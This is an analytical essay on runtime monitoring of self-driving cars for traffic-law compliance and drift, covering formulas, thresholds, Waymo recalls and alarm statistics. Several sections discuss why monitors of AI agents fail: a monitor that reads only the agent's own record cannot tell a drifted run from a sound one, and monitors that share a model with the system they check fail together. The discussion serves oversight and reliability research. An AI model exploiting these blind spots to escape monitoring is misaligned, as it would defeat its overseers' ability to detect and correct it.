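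SENTIL can also test rules about probability, for example that the chance of driving the next ten seconds without a collision is at least 0.99. It uses calibration data to model the sensors' errors and generates many possible true values for each reading. It then tests the rule on all of them and uses the share that pass as the estimated probability. In a simulated city drive, the vehicle was inside its lane-keeping limit of 0.3 metres at second 347, but the estimated chance of avoiding a collision had fallen to 0.94, and SENTIL reported a violation. Under Quansah and Bonnah's definitions, a rule of this type has a robustness value of plus or minus infinity, so a probability of 0.94 scores the same as one of 0.10. Measuring how far the probability is from the threshold requires logging the probability itself.

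The specification for that simulated drive also required the vehicle to stay more than 5 metres from any obstacle at all times. Taken literally, this forbids queuing at a normal distance behind another car at a red light. Because an "at every moment" requirement is scored by its smallest value over the drive, a single close stop would violate it for the whole drive.

### One gap, two verdicts

Laws often ask for a "safe" or "sufficient" following distance without giving a number. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical model of safe driving, provides one by assuming a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as its developer is prepared to guarantee. The required gap is:

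d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind, and B the braking of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². By the time the car behind starts to brake, it is travelling at 16.5 m/s. The rest depends on b:

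| Distance (m) | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered by the car behind before it brakes | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Covered by the car behind while braking | 34.0 | 22.7 |
| Covered by the car in front while braking (subtracted) | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Required gap | 27.8 | 16.5 |

A 20-metre gap falls short by 7.8 metres in the first column and complies with 3.5 metres to spare in the second. A law that requires only a safe distance doesn't determine which column is right. The braking a developer can guarantee depends on the tyres, the load, the road surface and how cautious the developer is. With the values Yu and colleagues take from earlier studies, including braking of about 2.1 m/s² for the car behind, the required gap at the same speeds is about 52 metres.

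These parameters also affect what a developer can infer about drift from a violation log. If a software update changes b from 4 to 6 in the monitor, every gap between 16.5 and 27.8 metres at this speed becomes compliant, and the violation count falls even though the vehicle drives as before. A developer who compares counts across releases therefore needs to keep the monitor's parameters fixed or recompute the old verdicts with the new values.

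### Setting thresholds from human driving

The most obvious objection to turning traffic law into formulas is that its wording is vague. Chinese law allows a lane change if it "does not impede" other vehicles, and forbids turning vehicles to "interfere" with those going straight. Yu and colleagues argue that thresholds from theoretical safety models are too strict for judging violations, partly because it is hard to blame drivers for breaking a standard that most people don't meet. In their recordings, most vehicles left smaller gaps during lane changes than the responsibility-sensitive safety model requires.

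They instead set thresholds from the behaviour of human drivers, using drone recordings of Chinese traffic and two principles. A manoeuvre should leave enough room to avoid a collision ("No Crashes") and should not make other road users brake or steer noticeably ("No Changes"). The group based the six-second limit in the lane-line rule on how long vehicles overlapped the line during lane changes, which was no more than six seconds in 99.04 per cent of cases.

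The group counted the car behind in the target lane as "impeded" if it decelerated at more than 0.7 m/s², a value based on a UN rule about when brake lights come on, or if it strayed outside the normal range of positions within its lane. The car behind was clearly affected in 33 of the 767 lane changes that remained after filtering. The group then used an optimisation program to fit a line for the minimum gap. The minimum is 13.6 metres when both cars are travelling at the same speed, and it rises by 3.4 metres for each metre per second that the car behind is faster, up to 50 metres.

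By the paper's scoring, this line produced 160 false alarms and 8 misses among the 767 lane changes, so most of the violations it reported were false. This is strange for a monitor meant for government enforcement, where false alarms are less tolerable according to the paper. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the group chose a minimum time difference of 3.4 seconds, which gave 9 false alarms and 42 misses among 341 turns. The lane-change check therefore overcounts violations while the left-turn check undercounts them, so their counts are not directly comparable.

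The 2022 version used the same highway dataset but defined "impede" differently, with a minimum gap of 14 metres and a minimum time to collision of 2.3 seconds. If a vehicle changes lanes 20 metres in front of a car closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is four seconds, so the manoeuvre passes the 2022 check. It fails the 2024 check, which requires 30.6 metres.

Human driving data gives a threshold that others can inspect and reproduce, which is better than an engineer's guess. But the threshold describes what drivers usually do, which can differ from what the law requires. When Yu and colleagues applied the law's explicit 50-metre rule to their recordings of a slightly congested highway, 84 per cent of the vehicles they checked were too close. If the law had only said "a sufficient distance", thresholds derived from the same drivers would probably have allowed much of this behaviour.

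The standard for a correct verdict was the other driver's reaction, not a judgment by a court or police officer. This standard is noisy because, as the paper acknowledges, some drivers brake even when there is plenty of room and others don't react when there is little. The group also used the same 767 lane changes to choose the threshold and count its errors, which tends to make a threshold look more accurate than it will be on new data.

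The field test was more independent in one respect, because the group staged the violations and so knew the right answers in advance. In three scenarios, the vehicle followed another too closely, cut in front of it, and drove along a lane line, and the monitor reported each violation. In the lane-line scenario, the vehicle touched the line at 30 seconds and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds, when the six-second limit ran out. The test shows that the software calculates its formulas correctly on a real vehicle, but it can't show that six seconds is the right reading of the law.

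### Twenty systems and a two-hour drive

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and laws change, so Jian and colleagues, who monitored the 20 driving systems at the Chinese competition, use a language model for much of the work. They split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and listed 227 tags that describe traffic situations. The language model assigns each provision the tags it depends on. A provision applies to a scene when all of its tags are present, and the model then rewrites it as something the vehicle must or must not do.

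Judged against the team's own annotations, the model found 95 per cent of the correct tags, and 76 per cent of the tags it assigned were correct. An extra tag makes a provision apply in fewer situations than it should, because a situation has to match every tag. Without special training, the model often tagged provisions about traffic lights with "intersection". If that tag ended up in the working rules, the provision would not apply to a traffic light on a straight stretch of road, and the monitor would report nothing there.

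The rewritten requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of word overlap with the team's handwritten answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The other methods tested scored much lower, but word overlap is a weak measure of legal accuracy because phrases with opposite meanings, such as "may overtake" and "may not overtake", can share most of their words.

At the competition, the monitor judged the systems in 15 scenarios that the team had designed to provoke violations, so the high violation rates don't represent ordinary driving. The paper states that all the monitoring results "have been verified and proven to be accurate by experts". This is the closest any of the three monitors comes to an independent check of its verdicts on unscripted driving. But the statement gives no method and no figure for missed violations. It matters a lot whether the experts saw the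 monitor's verdicts before making their own, and whether they also examined episodes that the monitor had passed, because checking only the reported violations wouldn't reveal any that it missed.

Quansah and Bonnah tested SENTIL on a physical autonomous vehicle during a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive on public roads. SENTIL ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, and checked 60 specifications 85 times a second. The slowest cycle took 11.09 milliseconds, just under the 11.76-millisecond limit. SENTIL reported 23 violations, including three in dense merging traffic where the estimated chance of avoiding a collision fell below the required level.

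The drive is good evidence that cheap hardware can run many checks at once, but the account of it includes no independent review to confirm that the 23 violations were real. The specifications were mainly engineering limits on things like acceleration and lane position, so even a correct report might not mean that the vehicle had broken a traffic law. In separate tests on five formulas, SENTIL gave the same robustness values as an established monitor. This supports its arithmetic, though two monitors given the same wrong formula would also agree.

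### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Drivers sometimes have good reason to break a rule. Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Law compliance decision making for autonomous vehicles on highways*, argue that automated vehicles should follow traffic law when it is safe, but be able to deviate from it in dangerous situations. A monitor with no exceptions for such situations will report these deviations as violations.

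One way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rules. Chinese driving guidance recommends that an overtaking vehicle travel 15 km/h faster than the one it is passing, and Yu and colleagues waive this in their 2022 formulas when it would mean speeding. Manas and colleagues describe early work in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, that treated laws as obligations a driver could sometimes justifiably break. Both approaches work for exceptions someone has anticipated. But the 2024 monitor still reported thousands of drivers for going below the minimum speed when traffic made it hard to reach. Yu and colleagues had suggested a module that would cancel violations of non-mandatory rules based on surrounding conditions, but left it to future work.

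Rulebooks handle conflicts between norms more generally, by ranking the norms by importance. In one version that Manas and colleagues describe, developers sort the rules into classes and put the classes in strict order, so any two rules have equal priority or one outranks the other.

Ranking the rules goes further than listing exceptions, because nobody has to foresee the particular obstacle that makes a vehicle cross a line. However, someone still has to rank the rules correctly, and the vehicle has to identify correctly which rules are at stake. A rulebook could have kept Waymo's cars waiting at school buses despite a bad prediction, but it doesn't protect against a mistake about a top-ranked rule. If the software detects an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle crosses the line to avoid it, and a monitor that uses the same data and ranking classifies the crossing as permitted.

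Ranking can therefore hide drift. If an update caused a vehicle to detect imaginary obstacles ten times as often, the number of unexcused violations might not change. A developer can reduce this problem by recording excused violations separately and investigating any sudden rise in them, even if each one looked justified.

### What legal review can settle

Lawyers can check whether a formula reflects the law, provided they can read it. Manas and colleagues describe a method for translating legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic, with diagrams meant to be clear to both engineers and legal experts. A reviewer would have a good chance of noticing from such a diagram that the 100-metre half of a following-distance rule was missing. The 60-second limit on "until" in the school bus example would be easier to overlook, because the problem only appears when a bus takes a long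 time to load.

Some researchers have used proof software to verify rules such as safe following distance. These proofs show what follows from the formula under stated assumptions, but people must still judge whether the formula matches the law.

Where the law is vague, lawyers may not agree on a threshold either. Yu and colleagues think government agencies and other stakeholders should set the final values together. If a regulator published a braking value for the following-distance formula, the 20-metre gap would be clearly legal or illegal, though it might still be dangerous on a wet road.

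A more demanding review would test the monitor's verdicts rather than its formulas. Traffic police or lawyers would watch and judge recorded episodes without knowing what the monitor had reported. Many of the episodes would need to be ones the monitor had passed, because any violations it missed would be among them. Jian and colleagues' experts may have done something like this, but their paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

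### How exact a check needs to be

None of these replies fully deals with unwritten norms, because legal review and ranking both require written rules. Human data can help a little, because the "No Changes" principle doesn't depend on any particular law. If other drivers start braking more often around a vehicle, its driving may have become worse, even if no legal article covers the change. But braking data wouldn't reveal that a vehicle hesitates for four seconds at every green light, because this annoys the drivers behind it without making them brake.

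For written norms, detecting drift requires less accuracy than deciding guilt, because a check with a slightly wrong threshold can still reveal a change. Suppose the law requires a gap of 30 metres and the check uses 20. If a vehicle's usual gap falls from 40 metres to 15, the check reports far more violations than before. But it does not detect a fall from 40 to 25, so an inaccurate threshold misses some drifts, though not the largest.

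An error in a trigger is more serious. The first version of the school bus rule misses cars that never stop, however many buses they pass. Developers can look for such errors by comparing how often a check applied with how often the vehicle met the situation the check was written for. If a vehicle encountered 400 stopped school buses in a month and its school bus check applied to only 40 of them, the absence of violations doesn't show that it behaved correctly around the other 360.

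## What the vehicle's own records can and cannot show

Comparing 40 applications of a school bus check with 400 stopped buses requires knowing that there were 400. If that figure comes from the vehicle's own detections, both counts omit any bus the software failed to detect. The comparison will then expose a badly written trigger for the check, but not missed detections.

A vehicle that monitors itself depends on its records, and even accurate records can't answer every question. Some answers depend on events that haven't happened yet, and others already exist but are not in its records.

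### Confirmed, refuted or still open

In *PSL Model Checking and Run-time Verification via Testers* (2006), Pnueli and Zaks asked when it is worth continuing to monitor a system. They call a property monitorable after a given sequence of events if some finite continuation would show conclusively whether the system satisfies it. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart build monitors with three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

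A single crossing refutes the rule that a vehicle never crosses a stop line on red, but no record can confirm the rule, because the vehicle may run the next light. Another rule might require a vehicle with a failed sensor to eventually stop in a safe place. A record of such a stop confirms that the vehicle followed this rule, but until then no finite record can show a violation, because the vehicle might still stop later.

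A developer would want the sensor rule to hold for every failure, but without a deadline, no finite record can confirm or refute that. Another failure may always come, and the vehicle may still respond to the latest one. If the vehicle must stop within 60 seconds of each failure, however, one failure followed by 61 seconds of driving refutes the rule. The time limits in traffic formulas therefore make vague wording precise and also allow records to show some breaches that they otherwise could not.

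A monitor can also give a final verdict on an episode once it has ended. For example, after a school bus has retracted its stop arm and driven away, the monitor can conclusively judge how the vehicle treated that bus, but not how it will treat the next one.

Drift is by definition a lasting change. If a vehicle starts to brake late on Monday, Tuesday's record can't show whether the change will last, so a developer has to choose a period, such as four weeks, after which a change counts as lasting.

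*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every system, whether it will always keep its goal by analysing its software instead of waiting to observe its conduct. The researchers imagine a system that simulates an arbitrary computer program and switches to a different goal if that program ever halts. Predicting whether this system will always keep its goal requires predicting whether the program halts, which Turing showed no algorithm can do in general. But the proof assumes unlimited memory and an unlimited future. The researchers note that simulation can check any fixed period, so the theorem matters little for a vehicle with a service life of some years. For a vehicle, the larger obstacle is the number of traffic situations to simulate.

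### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues also prove a result about monitoring, and this result is more relevant to vehicles. They write about AI agents (programs that carry out long chains of tasks) drifting away from a goal that a person or institution has set. They give autonomous driving as an example of a task that needs oversight, but they don't apply the proof to traffic rules, and the driving examples that follow are not theirs.

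The argument runs as follows:

1. Two possible runs leave exactly the same internal record, but the system has drifted in one of them and not in the other. The record covers everything the system can read, including inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs.
2. The monitor's verdict depends only on this record and on settings fixed in advance.
3. The monitor therefore gives the same verdict on both runs.
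4. Since the right verdicts differ, the monitor is wrong about one of the runs.

A second monitor that reads the same record can't distinguish the two runs either, and neither can a vote among ten such monitors. The proof puts no limit on computing power, so a more sophisticated monitor doesn't help. Li and colleagues compare the problem to checking a reference in a paper's bibliography. An entry with plausible authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so the only way to find out is to search the literature.

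The fact missing from a vehicle's records might be the presence of a police officer. Suppose a vehicle approaches a green light while an officer, hidden from every sensor by a parked lorry, holds up a hand to stop traffic. The vehicle drives through. On another day it drives through the same green light with no officer there, and the two recordings match. The vehicle disobeyed an order on the first day, but its check for obeying officers returns "not applicable" on both days.

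The hidden officer example involves a single violation, but drift is a change over time. Suppose a software update leaves the perception module unable to detect officers in dark raincoats at night. The vehicle used to obey these officers and now drives past them. Its log of detected objects contains no officers in those scenes, so the check never applies. The log could have been the same if the police had posted no officers at night that month.

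The camera images may show the officers even though the software didn't detect them, in which case a person watching the video could find them. The two months would then match in the object log but differ in the full recording. A company that keeps only object logs to save storage may be unable to tell apart runs that the images would have distinguished.

Premise 1 therefore needs its own argument. Li and colleagues state explicitly that someone has to establish that such a pair of runs exists for the deployment in question. A goal set from outside the system isn't enough to produce such a pair.

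The developer can also word the norm so that neither drive past the parked lorry breaks it, for example by requiring the vehicle to obey any officer whom a careful driver could see from its position. This may be a fair standard for blame, but the vehicle would still enter a junction that an officer had closed, and the developer would presumably want to know.

### Evidence short of certainty

The proof rules out a monitor that is right about every possible run. Developers rarely need one, and a monitor that is usually right could still show that a vehicle's conduct is getting worse.

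Bayes' rule gives a more graded version of the argument:

odds of drift after reading the record = odds before × P(record | drift) / P(record | no drift)

If the record is equally likely with or without a hidden officer, the last fraction equals 1 and reading the record doesn't change the probability that an officer was there. A monitor can still use a probability, say one in 10,000 junctions, but that number has to come from a source other than the record. If hidden officers became ten times as common and the records stayed the same, the monitor's estimate wouldn't change.

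Most real records are more informative than this. Suppose a vehicle usually logs about 30 officers a month, and after an update it logs 20. Under the standard Poisson model for random counts, a count of 20 is about 6.6 times as likely if the vehicle now misses a third of officers than if nothing has changed. That is moderate evidence of a fault, but the count would be just as likely if the vehicle still worked properly and the police had posted a third fewer officers. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs police rosters, human review of a sample of video, or some other count that doesn't depend on the vehicle's detections.

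Li and colleagues accept that statistical detectors can be useful if someone has tested them under stated conditions. They argue that this audit still depends on outside information, because people must supply correct labels for a sample of cases. The labels also go out of date, since the correct response to an input can change while the inputs look the same. Monitoring the inputs alone can't reveal such a change, for instance when a city changes what a flashing signal requires.

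### Information that separates the runs

Anything that differs between two runs can in principle be used to tell them apart. According to Li and colleagues, a correct verdict is possible if and only if all possible runs with the same record and the same added information also have the same verdict. They use the term "anchor" for the point where the added information enters.

Sometimes the vehicle records the missing evidence later. A few seconds after it passes the parked lorry, its side or rear camera may record the officer. These frames come too late for a monitor that must decide before the junction, but one that reviews the trip afterwards can use them. Since drift builds up over many trips, a monitor designed to detect it can usually wait until then.

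Maps help with permanent features. If a branch hides a stop sign and the vehicle drives through, a map that marks the sign lets the self-monitor record a violation instead of "not applicable". An ordinary map doesn't show officers or temporary lane closures, but another vehicle in the fleet may have passed the junction a minute earlier with a better view of them. If the self-monitor uses that vehicle's report, it no longer relies only on its own vehicle's record.

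None of this is much use unless the outside information arrives often enough. Li and colleagues offer a formula for how many units of work a system may complete between outside checks. If each unit is correct with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L units in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch is:

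L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

In the paper's example, where p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the answer is 13 units. For a vehicle that handles 99.99 per cent of junctions correctly, with a target of 90 per cent, the answer is 1,053 junctions.

The formula is a poor guide for detecting drift because it assumes that p never falls below its stated value, and harmful drift is a fall in p. If the vehicle's rate dropped to 99.9 per cent, the chance of getting through those 1,053 junctions without an error would be about 35 per cent instead of 90. The developer also needs outside evidence to estimate p, since the vehicle's own record may omit the errors that matter.

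### Wrong about the scene, or wrong about what to do

A driving system can break a rule because its description of the scene is wrong, or because it plans badly from a correct description. An independent check of the plan can catch bad planning, but if the check uses the same wrong description, it will usually approve the resulting conduct. Engineers call a fault that affects both the planner and the check a common-cause error.

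The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall was probably in the cars' planning, since they had already begun to yield. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin is closer to a perception error, because a check that relied on that answer would have repeated the mistake.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July, concerns cars that entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. It says the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Suppose a fleet has twelve such incidents, seven caused by wrong priorities and five by failure to recognise the zone. A self-monitor that takes its scene description from the driving software might report the first seven as violations and mark the other five "not applicable", because the description would contain no construction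 zone. If the developer then corrected the priorities, the log would show no violations, even though cars were still entering zones that the software had not recognised.

Recognition may have been the larger problem in the autumn. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, eight Waymo cars failed to identify freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, but three more entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November, and the company added further restrictions over the next two days. Taking cars off freeways is a cruder remedy than a self-monitor, but a more dependable one, because a self-monitor has to recognise the construction zone first.

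A vehicle may detect every object correctly and still fail to detect that it has broken a rule. Rivers describes a Waymo that tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars move slowly along a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them. The software may have detected each patrol car without classifying the group as an order to stay back, in which case a check for obeying police orders would have missed the violation. But the car also drove briefly onto the shoulder, and a check for that needs only the car's position and the lane markings. Checks for simple rules can therefore catch some failures that a check for the relevant rule misses, but only when the vehicle also breaks a simple rule.

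### An order that the car did not retain

Waymo's recall over police hand signals, number 26E087, shows how much a check on a vehicle's conduct depends on whether it retains earlier observations. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian news report, relays the company's description of a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped completely at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

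Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal crash record, may describe the same collision, but the exact date and street names are blacked out. At 10:01 a.m. on a day in May 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, and moved off after the cross traffic had cleared. The record lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries.

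According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its system did not fully maintain an officer's order while the officer was temporarily hidden. The car had perceived the order correctly, so the decisive fact was in an earlier part of its record, unlike in the case of the officer whom no sensor ever saw.

A check that reads only the current scene could say:

G[officer visibly signals stop → ¬enter]

Here "enter" means that the car drives into the junction, and G again means "at every moment". A check with memory uses W, the weak "until" from the school bus rule:

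G[officer signals stop → (¬enter W released)]

On a simplified version of the crash, with invented times, the two checks give these results:

| Time (s) | Event | Check on the current scene | Check with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The officer signals stop and the car waits | kept | open |
| 6 | Crossing traffic hides the officer and the car waits | not applicable | open |
| 15 | The junction looks clear and the car enters | not applicable | broken |

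The check with memory remains inconclusive while the car waits, because the car could still comply or not. It returns a result when the car enters, without needing another observation of the officer.

"Released" is hard to define in software. An officer may wave the car through, but may also walk away once the traffic lights are working again. If only a wave counts as a release, the monitor will report a violation when the car leaves after the officer has walked away. The developer could let orders expire after 30 seconds, but this would recreate the recalled fault whenever a line of lorries hid the officer for 40 seconds. A better condition might be that the car can clearly see where the officer stood and nobody is there.

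The monitor also has to store each order separately from the object tracker when the order first appears. Tracking software commonly deletes an object that has gone undetected for a set time. If the monitor and the planner both read the list of active orders from the same tracker, the order then disappears for both.

The crash alone doesn't show that the cars had drifted, since they may always have handled hidden officers this way. It was the only collision that Waymo linked to the fault, Tiền Phong reports, and one crash gives no rate to compare over time. There were probably more occasions when a car moved off too early and hit nothing. A check with memory could have counted these and established whether the cars had drifted. Waymo started distributing a correction in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, about six months after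 the crash.

### Why separate software can fail together

Giving the monitor its own perception software helps avoid common-cause errors only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the vehicle's software.

Software engineers similarly hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes, so that two teams' programs would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test inputs.

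Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but they had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, several had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers.

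Eckhardt and Lee had already given a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the chance that a detector misses an officer in a given scene. If two detectors each have this chance and are otherwise independent, the probability that both miss, averaged over all scenes, is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two average error rates gives only the first term. The variance adds to it whenever some scenes are harder than others.

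Suppose the driving software and the monitor each miss 1 per cent of officers overall. In 5 per cent of scenes, perhaps those with heavy rain at night, each misses 18.1 per cent, and in the rest each misses 0.1 per cent. Both will then miss about one officer in 610, rather than the one in 10,000 that multiplying the averages suggests. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of all officers therefore detects only about 84 per cent of those that the driving software misses, which are the ones the vehicle needs a second detector for.

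Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem and programs written by students, so its numbers don't carry over to vehicles. In later work on the same programs, they found that a majority vote among three still failed much less often, on average, than a single program, so the experiment doesn't show that a second program is worthless. But it is a mistake to claim a level of reliability by assuming that programs fail independently when nobody has measured whether they do.

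Learned perception systems can share a weakness for reasons besides a difficult specification. Two neural networks may have learned from the same images, with the same labelling errors, or started from the same pretrained model. Waymo's Driver and Critic share an underlying AI model, which is a reason to test whether they miss the same things, especially after an update to that model. Such an update could make the driving worse and the evaluation more lenient at the same time.

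### Comparing a camera with a laser scanner

Different kinds of sensor can provide more independence than different software for the same sensor. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) recall a 2016 crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the human driver recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. Both the driver and the cameras depended on visible contrast. A laser scanner would not have, because it measures distance using reflected pulses.

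Aslam and colleagues built a monitor based on this difference. One neural network detects objects in camera images and another in laser scans. Each lists every object's class, size, distance, detection time and confidence level. The monitor calculates a safety zone around the vehicle from factors such as its speed and steering angle, and discards objects outside that zone. It then tests whether the two lists agree within set thresholds. If they don't, the monitor marks the perception output as invalid, which can trigger a fallback response.

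The monitor is practical on the road because it needs no external record of the true scene. But it only checks whether the camera's and scanner's object lists agree, and they can agree because both omit the same object. If a lorry hides an officer from both sensors, neither list includes the officer and the monitor detects no inconsistency. The object lists also would not have prevented the crash in the hand-signal recall. They give an officer's class, size and distance but not the meaning of a raised hand, and the car had interpreted the signal correctly anyway.

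The group evaluated the monitor qualitatively, by running a model car through predefined scenarios in a laboratory. This can show that the method works in those scenarios, but not how often it would miss an error in city traffic.

The rate of disagreement may be more useful for detecting drift than any single disagreement. If an update caused the camera network to miss more pedestrians while the laser network stayed the same, the two would disagree more often. A developer could notice the increase without knowing which network was right in each case. Updating both networks together would weaken the method, since both might lose the same ability.

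### Which traffic light applies

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, report more specific limits from tests in the AirSim simulator. Their monitor judges whether a vehicle should stop or continue when a light turns from green to amber. It compares the vehicle's distance to the stop line with the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop safely and the longest distance from which it can cross before the amber phase ends. A vehicle that is too close to stop safely and too far away to cross in time is in the "dilemma zone".

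The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds at speeds up to 13 m/s, and the vehicle broke no traffic-light rules in runs at 30, 50 and 70 km/h. It detected every relevant light within 76 metres, but below 25 metres it had difficulty telling the relevant light from neighbouring ones.

Whether 76 metres is enough depends on speed and braking. With a response time of half a second and braking of 3 m/s², a vehicle needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 73 metres from 70 km/h, which leaves about 3 metres to spare at the higher speed. If a wet road reduces braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 85 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so the monitor detects the light too late.

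A monitor that only records conduct doesn't need such a long range, but the weakness below 25 metres affects it more. A red-light check applies at the stop line, and at 50 km/h a vehicle covers the last 25 metres in less than two seconds. If the left-turn lane has a red arrow and the straight-ahead lane has a green light, a monitor that confuses the two signals can report a violation that didn't happen or miss one that did.

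Memory could help here too. The monitor could identify the relevant light at 40 metres, where this difficulty did not arise in the tests, and then track it until the vehicle reached the line. A map that links each light to its lane would be a second way to identify the right one. However, if the driving software used the same map, an error in it would affect both systems. The vehicle could then run a red light in the turning lane while the monitor checked the green one beside it.

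## Detecting a change in how often norms are broken

Even with sound checks and complete records, a vehicle may encounter a situation too rarely to detect that its behaviour there has changed. Self-driving cars follow most traffic rules nearly all the time, so drift usually appears as a change in how often rare violations occur.

In a hypothetical example, a software release raises the rate at which a company's cars illegally pass stopped school buses from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 1,000. Each car meets two such buses a day.

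### One car and two thousand cars

Before the release, one car commits a violation about every 5,000 days, and afterwards about every 500 days. If its monitor catches every violation, the probability of recording none in a full year is 93 per cent at the old rate and 48 per cent at the new rate, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the rate has not changed. The company will probably have replaced the release by then.

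Engineers have a similar problem when they try to prove a vehicle safe by driving it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's system for motorway traffic jams, and warn that road testing alone would take a large fleet and many years. They get more from limited data by testing components separately. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Assuming the sensors fail independently, this gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 90,000 for the combined system. Reaching the same estimate by observing only the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

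A fleet collects data much faster than one car. In the school bus example, 2,000 cars meet 28,000 stopped buses a week and commit about 2.8 violations before the release and 28 after it. If their monitors catch half of these and make no false reports, the company expects 1.4 reports a week before the release and 14 after it. Under the Poisson model, an alarm set at six or more reports a week would go off falsely in about 0.3 per cent of weeks, or about once in six years, and would have a 99.4 per cent chance of detecting the increase in the first full week after the release.

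This is field monitoring using data from the cars' self-monitors. No single car could have detected the problem. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers also found their school bus fault from increased rates.

A company will want to check many norms, and if it checks 60 that the cars break as rarely as this one, an alarm set at six reports will go off falsely for one of them about every five weeks. Raising the threshold to eight reduces this to about once in three years and still gives a 97 per cent chance of detecting the tenfold rise in its first week. The higher threshold delays detection much more when the rise is small. If reports only doubled, to 2.8 a week, the alarm would take an average of about 15 weeks to go off with a threshold of six and more than two years with a threshold of eight.

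These figures assume that violations are independent. If one badly placed bus stop causes four violations in a morning, reports arrive in bunches and false alarms become more common than the model predicts.

### When the monitor misses the new violations

A larger fleet helps only if the monitors can detect the new violations. Suppose the release causes a new kind of violation that the monitors never catch. The company still receives 1.4 reports a week, all of the old kind. A fleet ten times as large would produce 14 reports a week both before and after the release.

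The monitors might also catch a few of the new kind of violation, which accounts for 25.2 of the 28 violations a week. If the monitors catch one in 18 of these, they add 1.4 reports a week, and a tenfold rise in violations appears in the log as a doubling. The developer could recognise the true size of the rise only by estimating the monitors' sensitivity to the new kind.

### Adding up the excess

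The weekly alarm is slow to detect a doubling because it ignores all earlier weeks. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that carries evidence forward, now known as the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test. For a rise from 1.4 to 2.8 reports a week, it works like this:

1. Choose a reference value between the two rates, in this case 2.
2. Each week, add the number of reports to a running total and subtract 2.
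3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, in this case 6.

At the old rate the total tends to fall by 0.6 a week, so it stays near zero. At the new rate it tends to rise by 0.8 a week. The reset stops a long good record from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. With invented counts, and a release at the end of week 4, the test might run as follows:

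| Week | Reports | Reports minus 2 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 (alarm) |

No week has more than four reports, so the weekly alarm at six never rings. A lower threshold for the running total would detect the change sooner but ring falsely more often. Under the Poisson model, the averages for one norm are:

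| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after reports double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running total reaches 4 | 1.4 years | 5 weeks |
| Running total reaches 6 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| Running total reaches 8 | 24 years | 10 weeks |
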